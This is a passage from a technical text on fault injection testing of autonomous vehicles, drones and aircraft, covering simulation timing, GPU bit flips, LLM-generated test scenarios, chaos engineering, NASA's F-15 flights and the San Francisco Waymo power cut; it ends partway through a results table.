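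The computer's commands can also go to either simulated or real actuators. Most benches simulate the brakes and steering. *From Code to Road* (2026) instead puts a real car on a test bench, measures its motion and passes the measurements to a simulated copy of the car in a virtual street. This includes real actuators in the test without driving the car on a road.

### Keeping simulated time in step

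The real computer keeps running while the simulator calculates, so the simulator must finish each step in less time than the step represents. The same requirement applies in *Vessim* (2023), a testbed for energy systems.

A simulator that runs slower than real time makes the onboard computer look faster than it is. If the simulation advances only 0.8 seconds per real second, a frame that takes the onboard computer 150 milliseconds to process takes only 120 milliseconds of simulated time. At 20 m/s, the simulated car travels 2.4 metres in that time instead of 3. The software also underestimates speeds if it calculates them with its own clock, so an obstacle that approaches at 20 m/s in the simulation appears to approach at 16 m/s.

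The test plan in *Aero-VPA* (2026), a design for a drone controller, discards any run in which the ratio of simulated to real time falls below 0.98. It also measures the delay on the link that carries images from the workstation to the onboard computer, because a real drone has no such link. Discarding slow runs could bias the results, since crowded scenes probably take longest to render and may also be the most dangerous. The plan requires testers to report the discarded runs, which at least makes such a bias easier to notice.

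The alternative is to make the simulator wait for the software at every step, called *lockstep*. In Project AirSim's *PX4 Lockstep Mode*, the autopilot's clock advances only when a new sensor update arrives. The simulation can then run on a slow workstation, and engineers can pause it to debug. But lockstep hides calculations that are too slow for real-time use. PX4 does not support lockstep on real flight hardware for this reason, according to an answer in MathWorks' *PX4 HITL simulation timing synch (lockstep) issue*.

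Some driving software, such as Baidu's Apollo, reads the time from the operating system. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) describes a small program that intercepts these requests and returns the simulator's time instead. The driving software needs no changes, and the two clocks always match. But the simulator waits for the software's command before advancing, so this method presumably hides slow calculations, as lockstep does.

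Engineers can check a test setup's timing by measuring *command age*, the time from a sensor reading to the command based on it. *C2Flight* (2026), a simulation framework for drones, compared command ages in simulation with those on physical computers. In its two more detailed modes, the distributions differed by less than 2.5% of the average command age. For an average of 100 milliseconds, the difference would be less than 2.5 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 5 centimetres. But each configuration had only three runs, with a little over 100 frames in total, too few to check delays that occur once in a thousand frames.

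An injector that runs too slowly adds an unintended delay, as Moradi's fault blocks could. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) timed 72 ways of degrading camera images and lidar scans on a test car's own computer. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a scan. Five of the camera effects and six of the 31 lidar effects were too slow on average. One snow effect took about 36 seconds per scan, while a simplified version took less than 2 milliseconds. The paper calls this test hardware-in-the-loop, but it replayed recorded data, so the car's commands had no effect on what the sensors delivered next.

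### The ADDT driving bench

*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a bench for self-driving software called the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin. An Ethernet cable connects a workstation running CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to a Jetson running the driving software. Yuan and Kurdahi used the same bench for FaultGene. They don't describe a particular car that the simulation is matched to, so under the definition used here the bench is a simulation rather than a digital twin.

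The Jetson processes three or six camera streams. The bench can inject three groups of faults:

- **Late or missing frames.** The injector delays the timestamps of camera frames. If a frame is later than the perception software tolerates, it counts as dropped.
- **Misaligned sensors.** The injector changes the numbers that describe each sensor's position and direction. If the software believes a camera points 1° further left than it does, it places an obstacle 30 metres ahead about half a metre too far left.
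- **Bit flips in the processors.** Two tools, LLFI for the CPU and NVBitFI for the graphics processor (GPU), change values in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on.

The realism of a camera misalignment depends on where the injector introduces it. A knock to a real camera shifts the image. If the injector changes only the driving software's settings, the image stays the same, and PilotNet, which steers from the image alone, would probably be unaffected. Moving the camera inside the simulator would affect both PilotNet and software that uses those settings.

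### Flipping bits in a real processor

The neural network injectors described earlier change weights and activations. NVBitFI works one level lower, on the machine instructions that the GPU executes. According to *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022), it adds code that changes the result of a chosen instruction in the program. The code can flip one bit or two neighbouring bits, or replace the result with a random number or zero. Apart from the added code, the program runs on the real chip at normal speed.

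A flip in a register can therefore affect more than the network's numbers. It may change a loop counter, so that a calculation stops early, or a memory address, so that the program reads the wrong data or crashes. For the braking car, a program crash could be worse than a wrong distance, because the program may stop sending braking commands.

A single flipped bit is often a poor imitation of a hardware fault. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into a simulation of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU that modelled its individual logic gates, and examined the faults that produced wrong results without any error message. About half of the 600 million wrong values were zero, often because a fault in the control logic had prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number", so a check for such values would miss almost all of the errors.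 Nearly all the rest were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of these had just one flipped bit.

The faults in that study were permanent and the GPU was much larger than a Jetson, so the percentages may not apply to a brief disturbance in a car. However, radiation tests also suggest that single-bit flips are too mild a fault model. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the misdetection rate of YOLOv3, an object-detection network, was 8.66 times as high in a neutron beam as single-bit injection had indicated. The team therefore extended NVBitFI to corrupt a result in a whole group of parallel threads at once.

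ADDT injects register-level bit flips at chosen locations, so its success rates may be too optimistic for the GPU. The rates also cover only runs in which a flip has occurred. To estimate the risk on the road, engineers would need to know how often such flips happen.

### What dropped frames and bit flips did

The table shows how often the system with separate perception, planning and control completed its drive. "Bench" refers to the reference results from ADDT for scenarios engineers wrote by hand, and "Generated" refers to scenarios written by FaultGene's language model.

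| Scenario | Source | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle following | Bench | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| | Generated | 97.92% | 96.05% | 95.91% | 92.37% |
| Sharp bend | Bench | 100.00% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| | Generated | 99.58% | 98.60% | 94.83% | 86.18% |
| Overtaking | Bench | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| | Generated | 94.83% | 85.25% | 71.69% | 62.33% |

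On the bench, raising the share of dropped frames from 1% to 10% cut the success rate by 42.5 percentage points in overtaking but only 5.4 in vehicle following. A position from 0.2 seconds ago is still nearly right when a car follows another at a steady distance, but during overtaking the gaps between vehicles change quickly and the car has to decide when to change lanes.

The number of frames lost in a row may matter more than the total. If overtaking takes 10 seconds, or 100 frames, and frames drop out independently, the chance of losing at least two in a row is about 1% at a 1% drop rate and about 60% at a 10% drop rate. Real frame drops probably cluster, as missed detections do, so the effect of a 10% drop rate could be better or worse than in this test.

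In the bit-flip tests, Yuan and Kurdahi injected one, three or five faults into perception, planning or control. Faults in perception did the least harm and faults in control the most, especially on sharp bends and when overtaking. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute this to the controller's direct influence on the actuators. Later stages and new camera frames can mask a perception error, but no software after the controller can correct its commands.

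This explanation is probably incomplete. At 100 commands a second, a single wrong command lasts 0.01 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 centimetres. That should seldom ruin a drive unless the error lasts longer. The controller in this system is a PID controller, which calculates

command = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*,

where *e* is the difference between the desired and actual value, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and the three *K*s are fixed settings. The integral is a running total that the controller keeps from one command to the next. If a flip makes this total far too large, the car keeps steering to one side until enough errors in the other direction have cancelled it. A PID controller also uses only a handful of numbers, and nearly all of them matter, whereas a perception network has millions of intermediate values, many with little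 influence on the result.

The ranking compares equal numbers of faults, but real faults would not be spread equally. The perception network does far more calculations than the controller, so it would probably receive most of the random flips. If it received 99 flips for every one in the controller, and 1% of its flips caused a failure compared with 30% in the controller, perception would cause more than three times as many failures. Engineers need both the expected number of flips in each part and the share that cause failures to decide which part to protect first.

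### FaultGene: scenarios written by a language model

Writing a test for the bench takes time because the fault has to occur at a moment when it can matter. FaultGene uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to write the tests. An engineer supplies an ordinary traffic scenario and specifies the fault's type, start and severity. The model then rewrites the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic.

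To train the test-writing model, Yuan and Kurdahi ran its early attempts on the bench. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of tests engineers had prepared by hand, and further checks tested for near-collisions, interrupted manoeuvres and similar effects. The first model received corrections, such as placing a car elsewhere or making the fault more severe, and tried again. Yuan and Kurdahi then trained it on the corrected versions of 600 combinations of scenario and fault, so it could write a new test in a single attempt.

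On 200 new combinations with the same driving system, 96% of the trained model's scenarios compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable, compared with 55% for a single attempt without the training. This baseline is weak, since an untrained model would probably have done better if it were given its error messages and allowed to try again.

The generated tests followed the bench results closely. Success rates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average for the system in the table and by less than 1 point for PilotNet. The order of the three scenarios was the same at every drop rate, and control faults were again the most harmful. The largest difference was 7.75 points in the most dangerous case (overtaking with 10% of frames dropped), where the generated tests were too mild. That difference may be partly chance. The bench percentages in the table are all consistent with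 240 runs each, which would give the 54.58% figure a margin of error of about 6 points.

Because the training rewarded scenarios that resembled the hand-written tests, close agreement shows only that the model can reproduce known weaknesses, not that it finds new ones. The checks also favoured scenarios in which the fault had a visible effect, so the share of failures in generated tests is a poor guide to how often such a fault would be dangerous in ordinary traffic. Yuan and Kurdahi acknowledge that the generator doesn't yet take timing into account, although timing is one of the main reasons for using the real computer.

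Language models can also write faults for conventional control units. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), they generated fault test cases for a real control unit connected to a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals. In one example, the injector multiplied the speed signal by a wrong factor. The faulty run is easier to compare with the golden run because the language model specifies a change to a signal and does not change the traffic.

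### The cost estimate

Yuan and Kurdahi assume that each run takes 2 minutes to set up and 10 minutes to execute, or 0.2 hours in total. They estimate that preparing a fault type by hand takes 12 hours, while FaultGene needs 10 minutes. For *R* runs and *K* fault types, the campaign takes

*T*_manual = 0.2*R* + 12*K* hours and *T*_generated = 0.2*R* + *K*/6 hours.

For 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, the estimated total is 440 hours with scenarios prepared by hand and 203 hours with generated ones. Preparation is 72 times as fast, but the whole campaign is only about twice as fast because the runs themselves take as long as before. With 10,000 runs, the time saved would shrink to about 11% of the total. The estimate leaves out the time needed to build the generator, including its hand-written reference tests, and any time engineers spend checking its scenarios.

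The running time is hard to reduce, because a real computer cannot run faster than real time. The 9,604 injections that gave a one-point margin of error for a neural network would take 80 days on one bench. Several benches could share the work, and each is fairly cheap. Yuan and Kurdahi put the hardware at less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test vehicle such as a Tesla Model Y, before insurance, maintenance, calibration and safety staff. All these times and prices are their assumptions. They did not test a physical vehicle, so their comparison covers cost but not whether a fault that stops the simulated car from overtaking would also stop a real one.

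## Injecting faults in the deployed system

Operational injection uses real brakes, tyres and weather, so the outcome of a fault does not depend on how well someone modelled them. It is also the only one of the three approaches that routinely puts people at risk, which restricts what faults engineers can inject, where and how often.

### Causing a fault in a complete machine

| Method | In the braking car | How engineers undo it | Main weakness |
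|---|---|---|---|
| Software hook | Added code passes on the last camera frame again | Switch off the hook, which takes effect at the next frame | Leaves out everything before the hook; uses processor time |
| Covered or unplugged sensor | Mud or tape on the lens; a disconnected camera cable | Stop the car and clean or reconnect the camera | Hard to start at an exact moment |
| Blocked or weakened actuator | A valve limits the brake pressure | Open the valve | Can damage parts and removes a means of stopping |
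| Cut communication | The modem is off, or a relay opens a data cable | Reconnect, then wait for the link to recover | Usually causes total loss, seldom wrong data |

A hook is code at a point where one program passes data to another. It can start a camera freeze exactly 30 metres from the obstacle and end it 1 second later. But if the hook sits after the camera software, it can only imitate known faults, as on a hardware bench. If engineers unplug the camera instead, they can see whether the camera software reports an error, restarts the camera or keeps repeating the last frame. A relay in the cable can make this disconnection with exact timing.

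Engineers also have to decide whether to remove the hook after testing. If they do, the released software differs from the software they tested, but if they leave it in, a mistake or an attacker could trigger the fault on the road.

### Closed site, supervised road and unsupervised service

"Operational" testing covers three settings that differ in who could get hurt and who could step in.

On a *closed site*, such as a test track, everyone present works on the test. Engineers can use a soft obstacle, clear the area around it and repeat the vehicle's approach to it many times. But the traffic is staged, so nobody reacts to the faulty vehicle with real surprise or impatience.

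In *supervised operation among the public*, a trained person on board can take over. If a truck slows on a motorway after a sensor failure, the drivers behind it, who haven't agreed to take part in the test, have to brake or change lanes. Their reactions help determine whether slowing was safe.

In *unsupervised service*, nobody on board can take over. Remote staff can often give advice, but they are a poor substitute for a driver. The truck developer Waabi rules out relying on remote systems for real-time control or anything critical to safety, because the network may be slow or fail (*From closed course to public roads*, 2025).

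### A safe procedure

For the braking car with a frozen camera, a careful test on a track could go as follows.

1. **State the expected response.** For example, "after a 1-second freeze, the car stops at least 3 metres before the obstacle". A vague expectation such as "the car copes" lets almost any result pass.
2. **Bound the harm.** The engineers choose a soft obstacle, keep people away from it and try the fault in simulation first. On the track they start with a short freeze at low speed.
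3. **Provide an independent override.** The override must reach the brakes without passing through the computer under test, and the engineers check it before they inject anything.
4. **Set abort conditions.** These are numbers that everyone knows beforehand, such as a distance at which the override brakes the car.
5. **Inject the fault** and record when it actually began and ended.
6. **Restore the car** and repeat the golden run, to confirm that the fault is gone.
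7. **Inspect the car** for hot brakes, worn tyres, loose connectors and stored error codes that could affect the next run.

The override and the abort conditions need the most thought, because an override takes time and distance. At 50 km/h the car needs 12 metres to stop, and it travels another 14 metres if the safety driver takes 1 second to react. The driver therefore has to decide to brake while the car is still 26 metres from the obstacle. The car normally starts braking by itself at 20 metres, so a driver who always intervened in time would interrupt every run, including the fault-free ones.

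An automatic override could wait longer. If a separate distance sensor triggers the brakes within 0.2 seconds, it can act at 15 metres and still stop the car just in time. A 1-second freeze ends with 16 metres to go, so the car can respond by itself and complete the test. With a 1.8-second freeze, the override brakes the car before the freeze ends. The engineers then learn only that the car had not braked by itself up to that point, and they have to calculate or simulate what it would have done next.

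A larger safety margin reduces what the engineers can learn from the test. To stop the car 3 metres short of the obstacle, the override would have to act at 18 metres, which would cut off the 1-second freeze too. A soft obstacle lets the engineers accept a late override.

Stopping is a safe response for a car on an empty track, but not for every machine. A drone that switches off its motors falls, so its override needs a tether, a parachute, or a second controller that can keep it in the air.

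### Chaos engineering and its assumptions

Online services routinely inject faults into systems that customers are using. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe in *Chaos Engineering* how the practice developed at Netflix. A program called Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, so that engineers would design services to survive the loss of any one machine.

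Their approach has four principles: predict that the system's normal behaviour will continue, inject events that could really happen, experiment on the live system, and automate the experiments so that they keep running as the software changes. At Netflix, the main measure of normal behaviour is the number of videos that start each second. Netflix tests the live system because it is impossible to make a complete and exact copy.

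*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein et al., 2019) describes one such experiment at Netflix. It tests the prediction that people can still watch videos when the service that remembers where they stopped watching fails. The platform randomly picks 1% of users for the experiment and another 1% as a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own small set of servers. Hooks in shared software libraries then make every call to the service fail, but only for the experimental group. If fewer videos start in that group than in the control group, the prediction was wrong.

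Netflix limits the damage with several rules. The experiments run on weekdays between 9 and 5 and together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. No experiment runs while Netflix is moving traffic away from a troubled region. The platform counts successful and failed video starts every second and ends an experiment that harms too many users. These measures are common in the field. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review with the same title as the 2017 article, lists automatic abort thresholds, procedures for returning to a known state, and limits on how far a fault can spread.

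The method rests on three assumptions that fail for a moving machine.

- **Quick rollback.** When Netflix stops an experiment, the next request goes through normally. When an engineer ends a camera freeze, the picture returns but the car is still 5 metres from the obstacle at 50 km/h. Netflix's fastest data are also a few seconds old, and in 3 seconds the car travels 42 metres.
- **Spare copies.** Another server can take over a failed request. A car may have a second computer or brake circuit, but no other car can take over its place in the lane.
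- **Small harm per failure.** A viewer whose video fails to start is annoyed and may cancel. Limiting an experiment to 1% of users therefore limits the total harm. Limiting a brake fault to 1% of a fleet still leaves cars that could kill someone.

Abort thresholds are also harder to set for a car. Netflix had to raise its error threshold considerably because a single malfunctioning device could make the count jump. Waiting for stronger evidence before aborting annoys Netflix's users a little more, but in the braking car it uses up stopping distance.

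*Beyond Resilience* (2026) sets a similar restriction for industrial control systems, where disturbances must stay within limits set by safety and by the process itself. Even for software, fewer of the sources reviewed in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) discuss testing live systems than discuss defining normal behaviour, another part of the method.

Much of the method still transfers to vehicles, including stating a prediction, using a control group and running experiments during staffed hours. Netflix's way of handling events too large to cause also transfers. Its engineers cannot switch off an entire Amazon data-centre region, so they act as if one had failed, redirect the traffic and observe what happens.

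Netflix also learned that a passed test covers only the fault it injected. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The hook could produce only one kind of error at that point, and the incident involved a different kind.

### NASA's F-15 flights with a neural network

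Aircraft engineers had to work without a rollback well before the term "chaos engineering" existed. In 2006, NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter with three small neural networks in its flight controller, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Unlike most networks in cars, these kept learning in flight. Their weights changed whenever the aircraft's motion differed too much from what the pilot commanded. NASA hoped such a system could help pilots land damaged aircraft.

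Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe two simulated failures:

- **A frozen tail surface.** The F-15's two stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. Software held the left one at its normal position for level flight, or 2° or 4° away from it. Pulling the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.
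- **A less stable aircraft.** Two small wings near the front, called canards, normally move with the angle of the airflow to keep the aircraft stable. Software multiplied the signal that moves them by a number between 0.8 and −0.5, where 1 is normal. Lower numbers make the aircraft less stable.

Both are live-signal injections. The stabilator stayed still because the software commanded it to, so the pilot could free it again at any time.

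#### The safeguards

Selecting a failure and engaging the network took up to 14 switch and button presses. The control room gave clearance before each selection. The pilot or flight test engineer then confirmed the selection aloud, and the control room checked it against the instruments. The pilot had three ways to disengage the experimental system.

The network ran on a single computer without a backup, so its commands passed through a limiter in the aircraft's main flight computers, which have four redundant channels. The limiter restrained rapid changes in the commands but allowed large, slow ones, because an aircraft with a frozen control surface needs a new balance. If a command kept pushing against this moving limit or crossed a fixed outer limit, the experimental system switched off. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that this happened a few times, and only when the pilots flew very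 aggressively.

Unusual combinations of control-surface positions can also overload the airframe. The team wanted to predict these loads with a program on board, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Instead, they allowed only manoeuvres with a predicted load of at most 70% of the design limit, and monitored the loads from the control room. Most loads stayed below 70%, but the load on the ailerons, the roll-control surfaces on the wings, sometimes reached 84%, so the margin was large enough to keep it within the design limit despite the prediction error.

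The pilots began with the mildest failures and practised disengaging the system mid-manoeuvre. In formation flight, they kept a wider gap than usual in case the aircraft jolted when the system disengaged. The risk of this jolt, rather than the fault itself, also led the team to rule out freezing the stabilator more than 4° from its normal position.

#### What flight showed that simulation had not

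The canard failure was milder in flight than in simulation because the real aircraft was more stable than its model. At a multiplier of −0.5, the failure left the network little to correct. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the team therefore used more negative multipliers in later flights. At −1.75, the aircraft was barely stable without the network.

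The benefit of the network became clear with stronger failures. The phase margin is how much extra lag the control loop can take before it starts to oscillate. At a multiplier of −1.5, it was 17° without the network and 46° with it. However, when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, the network's weights kept changing in a direction that could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

The frozen stabilator produced a less favourable result. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how hard it was to hold position precisely, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The table's figures come from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. With the network on, Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately.

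| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at normal position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

In both cases that Pilot B rated 7, the aircraft rocked from side to side in a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep the motion going. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to how the network's *dead zone* had been set. The dead zone is a range of errors that cause no learning, which stops the network from reacting to every small error. Engineers had flown fairly aggressive manoeuvres without failures in the simulator and set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw.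 In formation flight, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the part of the network that could have corrected the rocking hardly changed.

A fairly simple mathematical model was enough to explain the problem afterwards. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into the model, it reproduced the odd roll response, and changing one weight removed that response. So the model's physics was probably good enough, but it had lacked the weights that a real pilot's corrections would produce.

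The pilots adapted too. Pilot A gave the first frozen stabilator a 5 and complained of a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. The same failure got a 3 on a later flight. The pilots had started to push the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, apparently without noticing. Engineers could reset the network between runs, but the pilots kept what they had learned, so part of any apparent improvement may come from practice. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the severe failures.

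### What developers report from tracks and roads

The companies building driverless trucks now describe similar tests, mostly in their own publicity, so the following are company claims without independent confirmation.

Plus tested a truck on a 7.5-mile closed course in Ohio with nobody on board, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Plus Touts Driverless Safety Maneuver Testing Milestone* (2025). Its engineers simulated failures of the driving system, and a fallback system then had to choose between stopping in the lane and pulling over. Plus says the fallback worked reliably but does not give the number of tests or failures. Kodiak AI also injects faults on a track to trigger fallback manoeuvres near objects, on curves and in ordinary driving. Testing on curves is sensible because pulling over is harder when the truck has to steer and brake together.

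Aurora appears to go further and inject faults in highway traffic. The company says its trucks complete "dozens" of fault-injection tests a day. In the test it describes, the truck responds to the fault, then an onboard operator takes control and merges back onto the highway. Aurora counts the results as evidence for its *safety case*, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to operate without a human driver. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a chapter on failing safely, with sections on fault detection and redundancy.

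Thirty tests a day would add up to 7,500 in 250 working days, which is a large number for real vehicles but weak evidence on its own. If most of those tests disconnect the same sensor on the same quiet stretch, they show little about a steering fault in heavy traffic. To judge such a programme, an outsider would need to know which faults it includes, where they start, how often the truck responds wrongly and how often the operator has to step in early.

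Waabi has also run trucks on a closed course with no one on board, after adding backups for power, computing, steering and braking, and a system that monitors the truck for faults. Waabi doesn't mention injecting faults in its account of these runs. Such runs show that the truck can drive without a person when everything works, but they properly test the monitoring system only if a fault occurs.

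In an academic example from robotics, Gao and colleagues injected bit flips into a network controlling a real robot arm. The next section covers a study that includes real drone flights.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

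Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. Occasionally, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, according to a company statement reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), and the answers came late.

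The fault was in the support system for the cars, which received too many requests at once. The dark traffic lights were part of the surroundings, not a fault in the cars. The overloaded support system resembles the overloaded computer that delivers its results late, except that it included people.

Testing one car would not reveal that a power cut can overload the remote assistants, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 20 assistants each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. In a power cut, 1,000 cars each ask for help once per 10 minutes of driving, which is 100 requests a minute at first. The queue grows until 600 cars are standing still, each for about 15 minutes, and the other 400 send only 40 requests a minute. If the cars asked only once per 30 minutes of driving, they would send about 33 requests a minute and the same staff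 would keep up. In either case, a single test car at a junction with its traffic lights out would get an answer in half a minute.

Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote operator looks after, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures. Even if a fleet handles most junctions correctly, the remaining cars can still block a city if they all stop at the same time, so the number of successful crossings isn't enough to assess this risk.

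Some of the consequences would have been hard to predict from the queue alone. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also slow, and the city reported a wait of almost an hour in one case. Stalled cars held up traffic, which presumably slowed the people sent to retrieve them. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It promised an update that would let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests but would also mean that cars get less help when they are wrong.

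Engineers could test much of this without interfering with any cars. They could send the assistance centre simulated requests from 1,000 cars and measure the waiting time, just as Netflix simulates the loss of a region. To include the hotline and the retrieval crews, they could run an exercise with the city's emergency services.

### Blind spots

Real runs are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. NASA's ratings of the frozen stabilator came from two pilots, often with one rating per condition. Pilot A's first flight with the failure ended early because a flight-control channel had a real fault, before the pilot could try the same failure with the network on. By the next attempt, the pilot had more practice. A few successful runs can prove little, as a later section shows.

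Test plans for deployed systems usually leave out the most dangerous faults. Engineers can inject a complete brake failure at walking pace, but they can learn little from it about a failure at motorway speed, where tyres, brakes and traffic behave differently. They also cannot recreate a city-wide power cut with real traffic.

A real machine is also harder to observe. A simulator can record every variable at every step, whereas a car records only what its computers and network links have room for. NASA could not inject a programmed test signal into the F-15's control surfaces, so Bosworth had to reconstruct the stability figures from the pilot's stick movements and a model of the controller. For a neural network, engineers may have the image and the final command but not the activations in between, which makes it hard to determine where a fault was masked.

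Hooks can also delay the software, as Moradi's fault blocks could. Engineers can check for this by driving the same route three times: without the hook, with the hook installed but idle, and with the fault. A difference between the first two drives comes from the hook or from normal variation, and engineers can only separate the two by repeating the drives.

Finally, the people involved know that a test is under way. A safety driver who expects a fault in the next minute has both hands ready and may react in half the time of one who has sat through three uneventful hours. At 20 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1 second instead of 2 lets the car travel 20 metres less before responding. Engineers can hide the exact moment of the fault from the driver, as long as someone else can abort the test. If the test measures how quickly remote staff respond, they should not know the moment either.

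### The risk to bystanders

Tests on public roads expose people to injected faults without their consent. The main argument for these tests is that the same people will encounter the same faults anyway once the vehicles are in service, with no safety driver.

Suppose a truck responds wrongly to 2% of sensor failures, and a safety driver fails to correct 1% of those wrong responses. Injecting 500 failures on public roads would then reveal about ten wrong responses, of which the driver would fail to correct 0.1 on average. If the company skipped the tests and its fleet had 1,000 sensor failures a year in driverless service, the trucks would respond wrongly to about 20 of them, with no driver on board to correct them. With these invented figures, the tests prevent far more harm than they cause, provided the company fixes the problems it finds.

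After the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Such demands could add to the pressure to test deployed cars, though Koopman did not call for injecting faults among the public.

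On the other hand, the company gains from the tests while strangers carry part of the risk, and they can't opt out because they don't know which truck is about to fail. Netflix's users aren't asked about individual experiments either, but at worst they lose an evening's viewing. The risk can also fall on the same people repeatedly if a company runs all its tests on one stretch of road. In a milder form of this problem, Netflix could have learned more about rare devices by including more of their owners in its experiments, but it was reluctant to expose them to extra failures.

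The calculation above also compares road tests with no tests at all. In practice the alternative is a test track, where most wrong responses would show up without endangering the public. There is reason to test on public roads only when a fault's outcome depends on real traffic, for example on how other drivers react to a truck stopping on the hard shoulder. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the safety driver misses 1% of wrong responses. If the driver missed 20%, the 500 tests would cause two uncontrolled events instead of 0.1.

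Supervised tests on public roads seem defensible for faults that the vehicle has already handled on a track and that the safety driver has shown they can override in time. Disconnecting a camera that has a working spare might meet these conditions, but disabling a brake would not. Injecting a hazardous fault in unsupervised service is much harder to justify, because there is no safety driver to override it.

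## What happens when the same fault is injected in several settings

Engineers often assume that a test setting closer to the real machine reveals every fault that a less realistic setting reveals, and some more. Consistent with this assumption, the survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) reports that teams use simulation during development, because it is cheaper and faster, and the real robot for validation, because it is more realistic. To test the assumption, engineers have to inject the same fault in several settings and compare the outcomes.

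The comparison can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a fault that does harm in the test setting but not on the real machine. A *miss* is a fault that does harm on the real machine but not in the test setting. If a *hit* is a fault that does harm in both, two ratios describe how far engineers can trust a setting:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, and recall is the share of real failures that the simulation reveals. For the braking car, a false alarm might lead engineers to spend a week working on a camera freeze that the real car would handle safely. A miss could lead them to release a car that hits the obstacle.

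### Ten faults in a small drone

Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, injected ten software faults into the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone with four rotors. A Kalman filter estimates the drone's position and movement from motion sensor, camera and laser readings, and conventional PID controllers turn the estimate into motor commands. The drone has no learned component, so the results apply only to the kind of software that surrounds a neural network.

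The team used three settings:

- **Emulation.** A program called Renode imitates the drone's processor and runs the flight software against simulated physics.
- **Hardware-in-the-loop.** The drone's own processor runs the software against the same simulated physics.
- **Real flight.** The drone flies.

They also built a system model but could reproduce only four of the ten faults in it, because the model contains the controller's equations but not its software. They left the model out of the comparison.

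Two of the faults are real bugs from the drone's history that engineers at its manufacturer, Bitcraze, had struggled to reproduce and identify. The team wrote the other eight based on surveys of common faults in robots. Every run used the same ten-second flight, in which the drone rises to half a metre, moves 20 centimetres in one direction, then moves back and 20 centimetres to the side. Emulating the flight can take up to 12 hours, according to a guide to reproducing the experiments, published under the same title as the paper (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2025).

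The score for each run is the tracking error,

error = Σ |*r*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)|²,

where *r*(*t*) is the position the drone should have at time *t* and *p*(*t*) the position it has. Emulation and hardware-in-the-loop give the same score every time, so a fault counts as harmful there if it raises the score by more than a few units. Real flights vary, so the team allowed a rise of up to 20.

| Fault | Emulation | Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flight | Mismatch with real flight |
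|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden run) | 134 | 135 | 202 | – |
| Motor commands rounded down to zero | 2,813, harmful | 2,813, harmful | 2,488, harmful | None |
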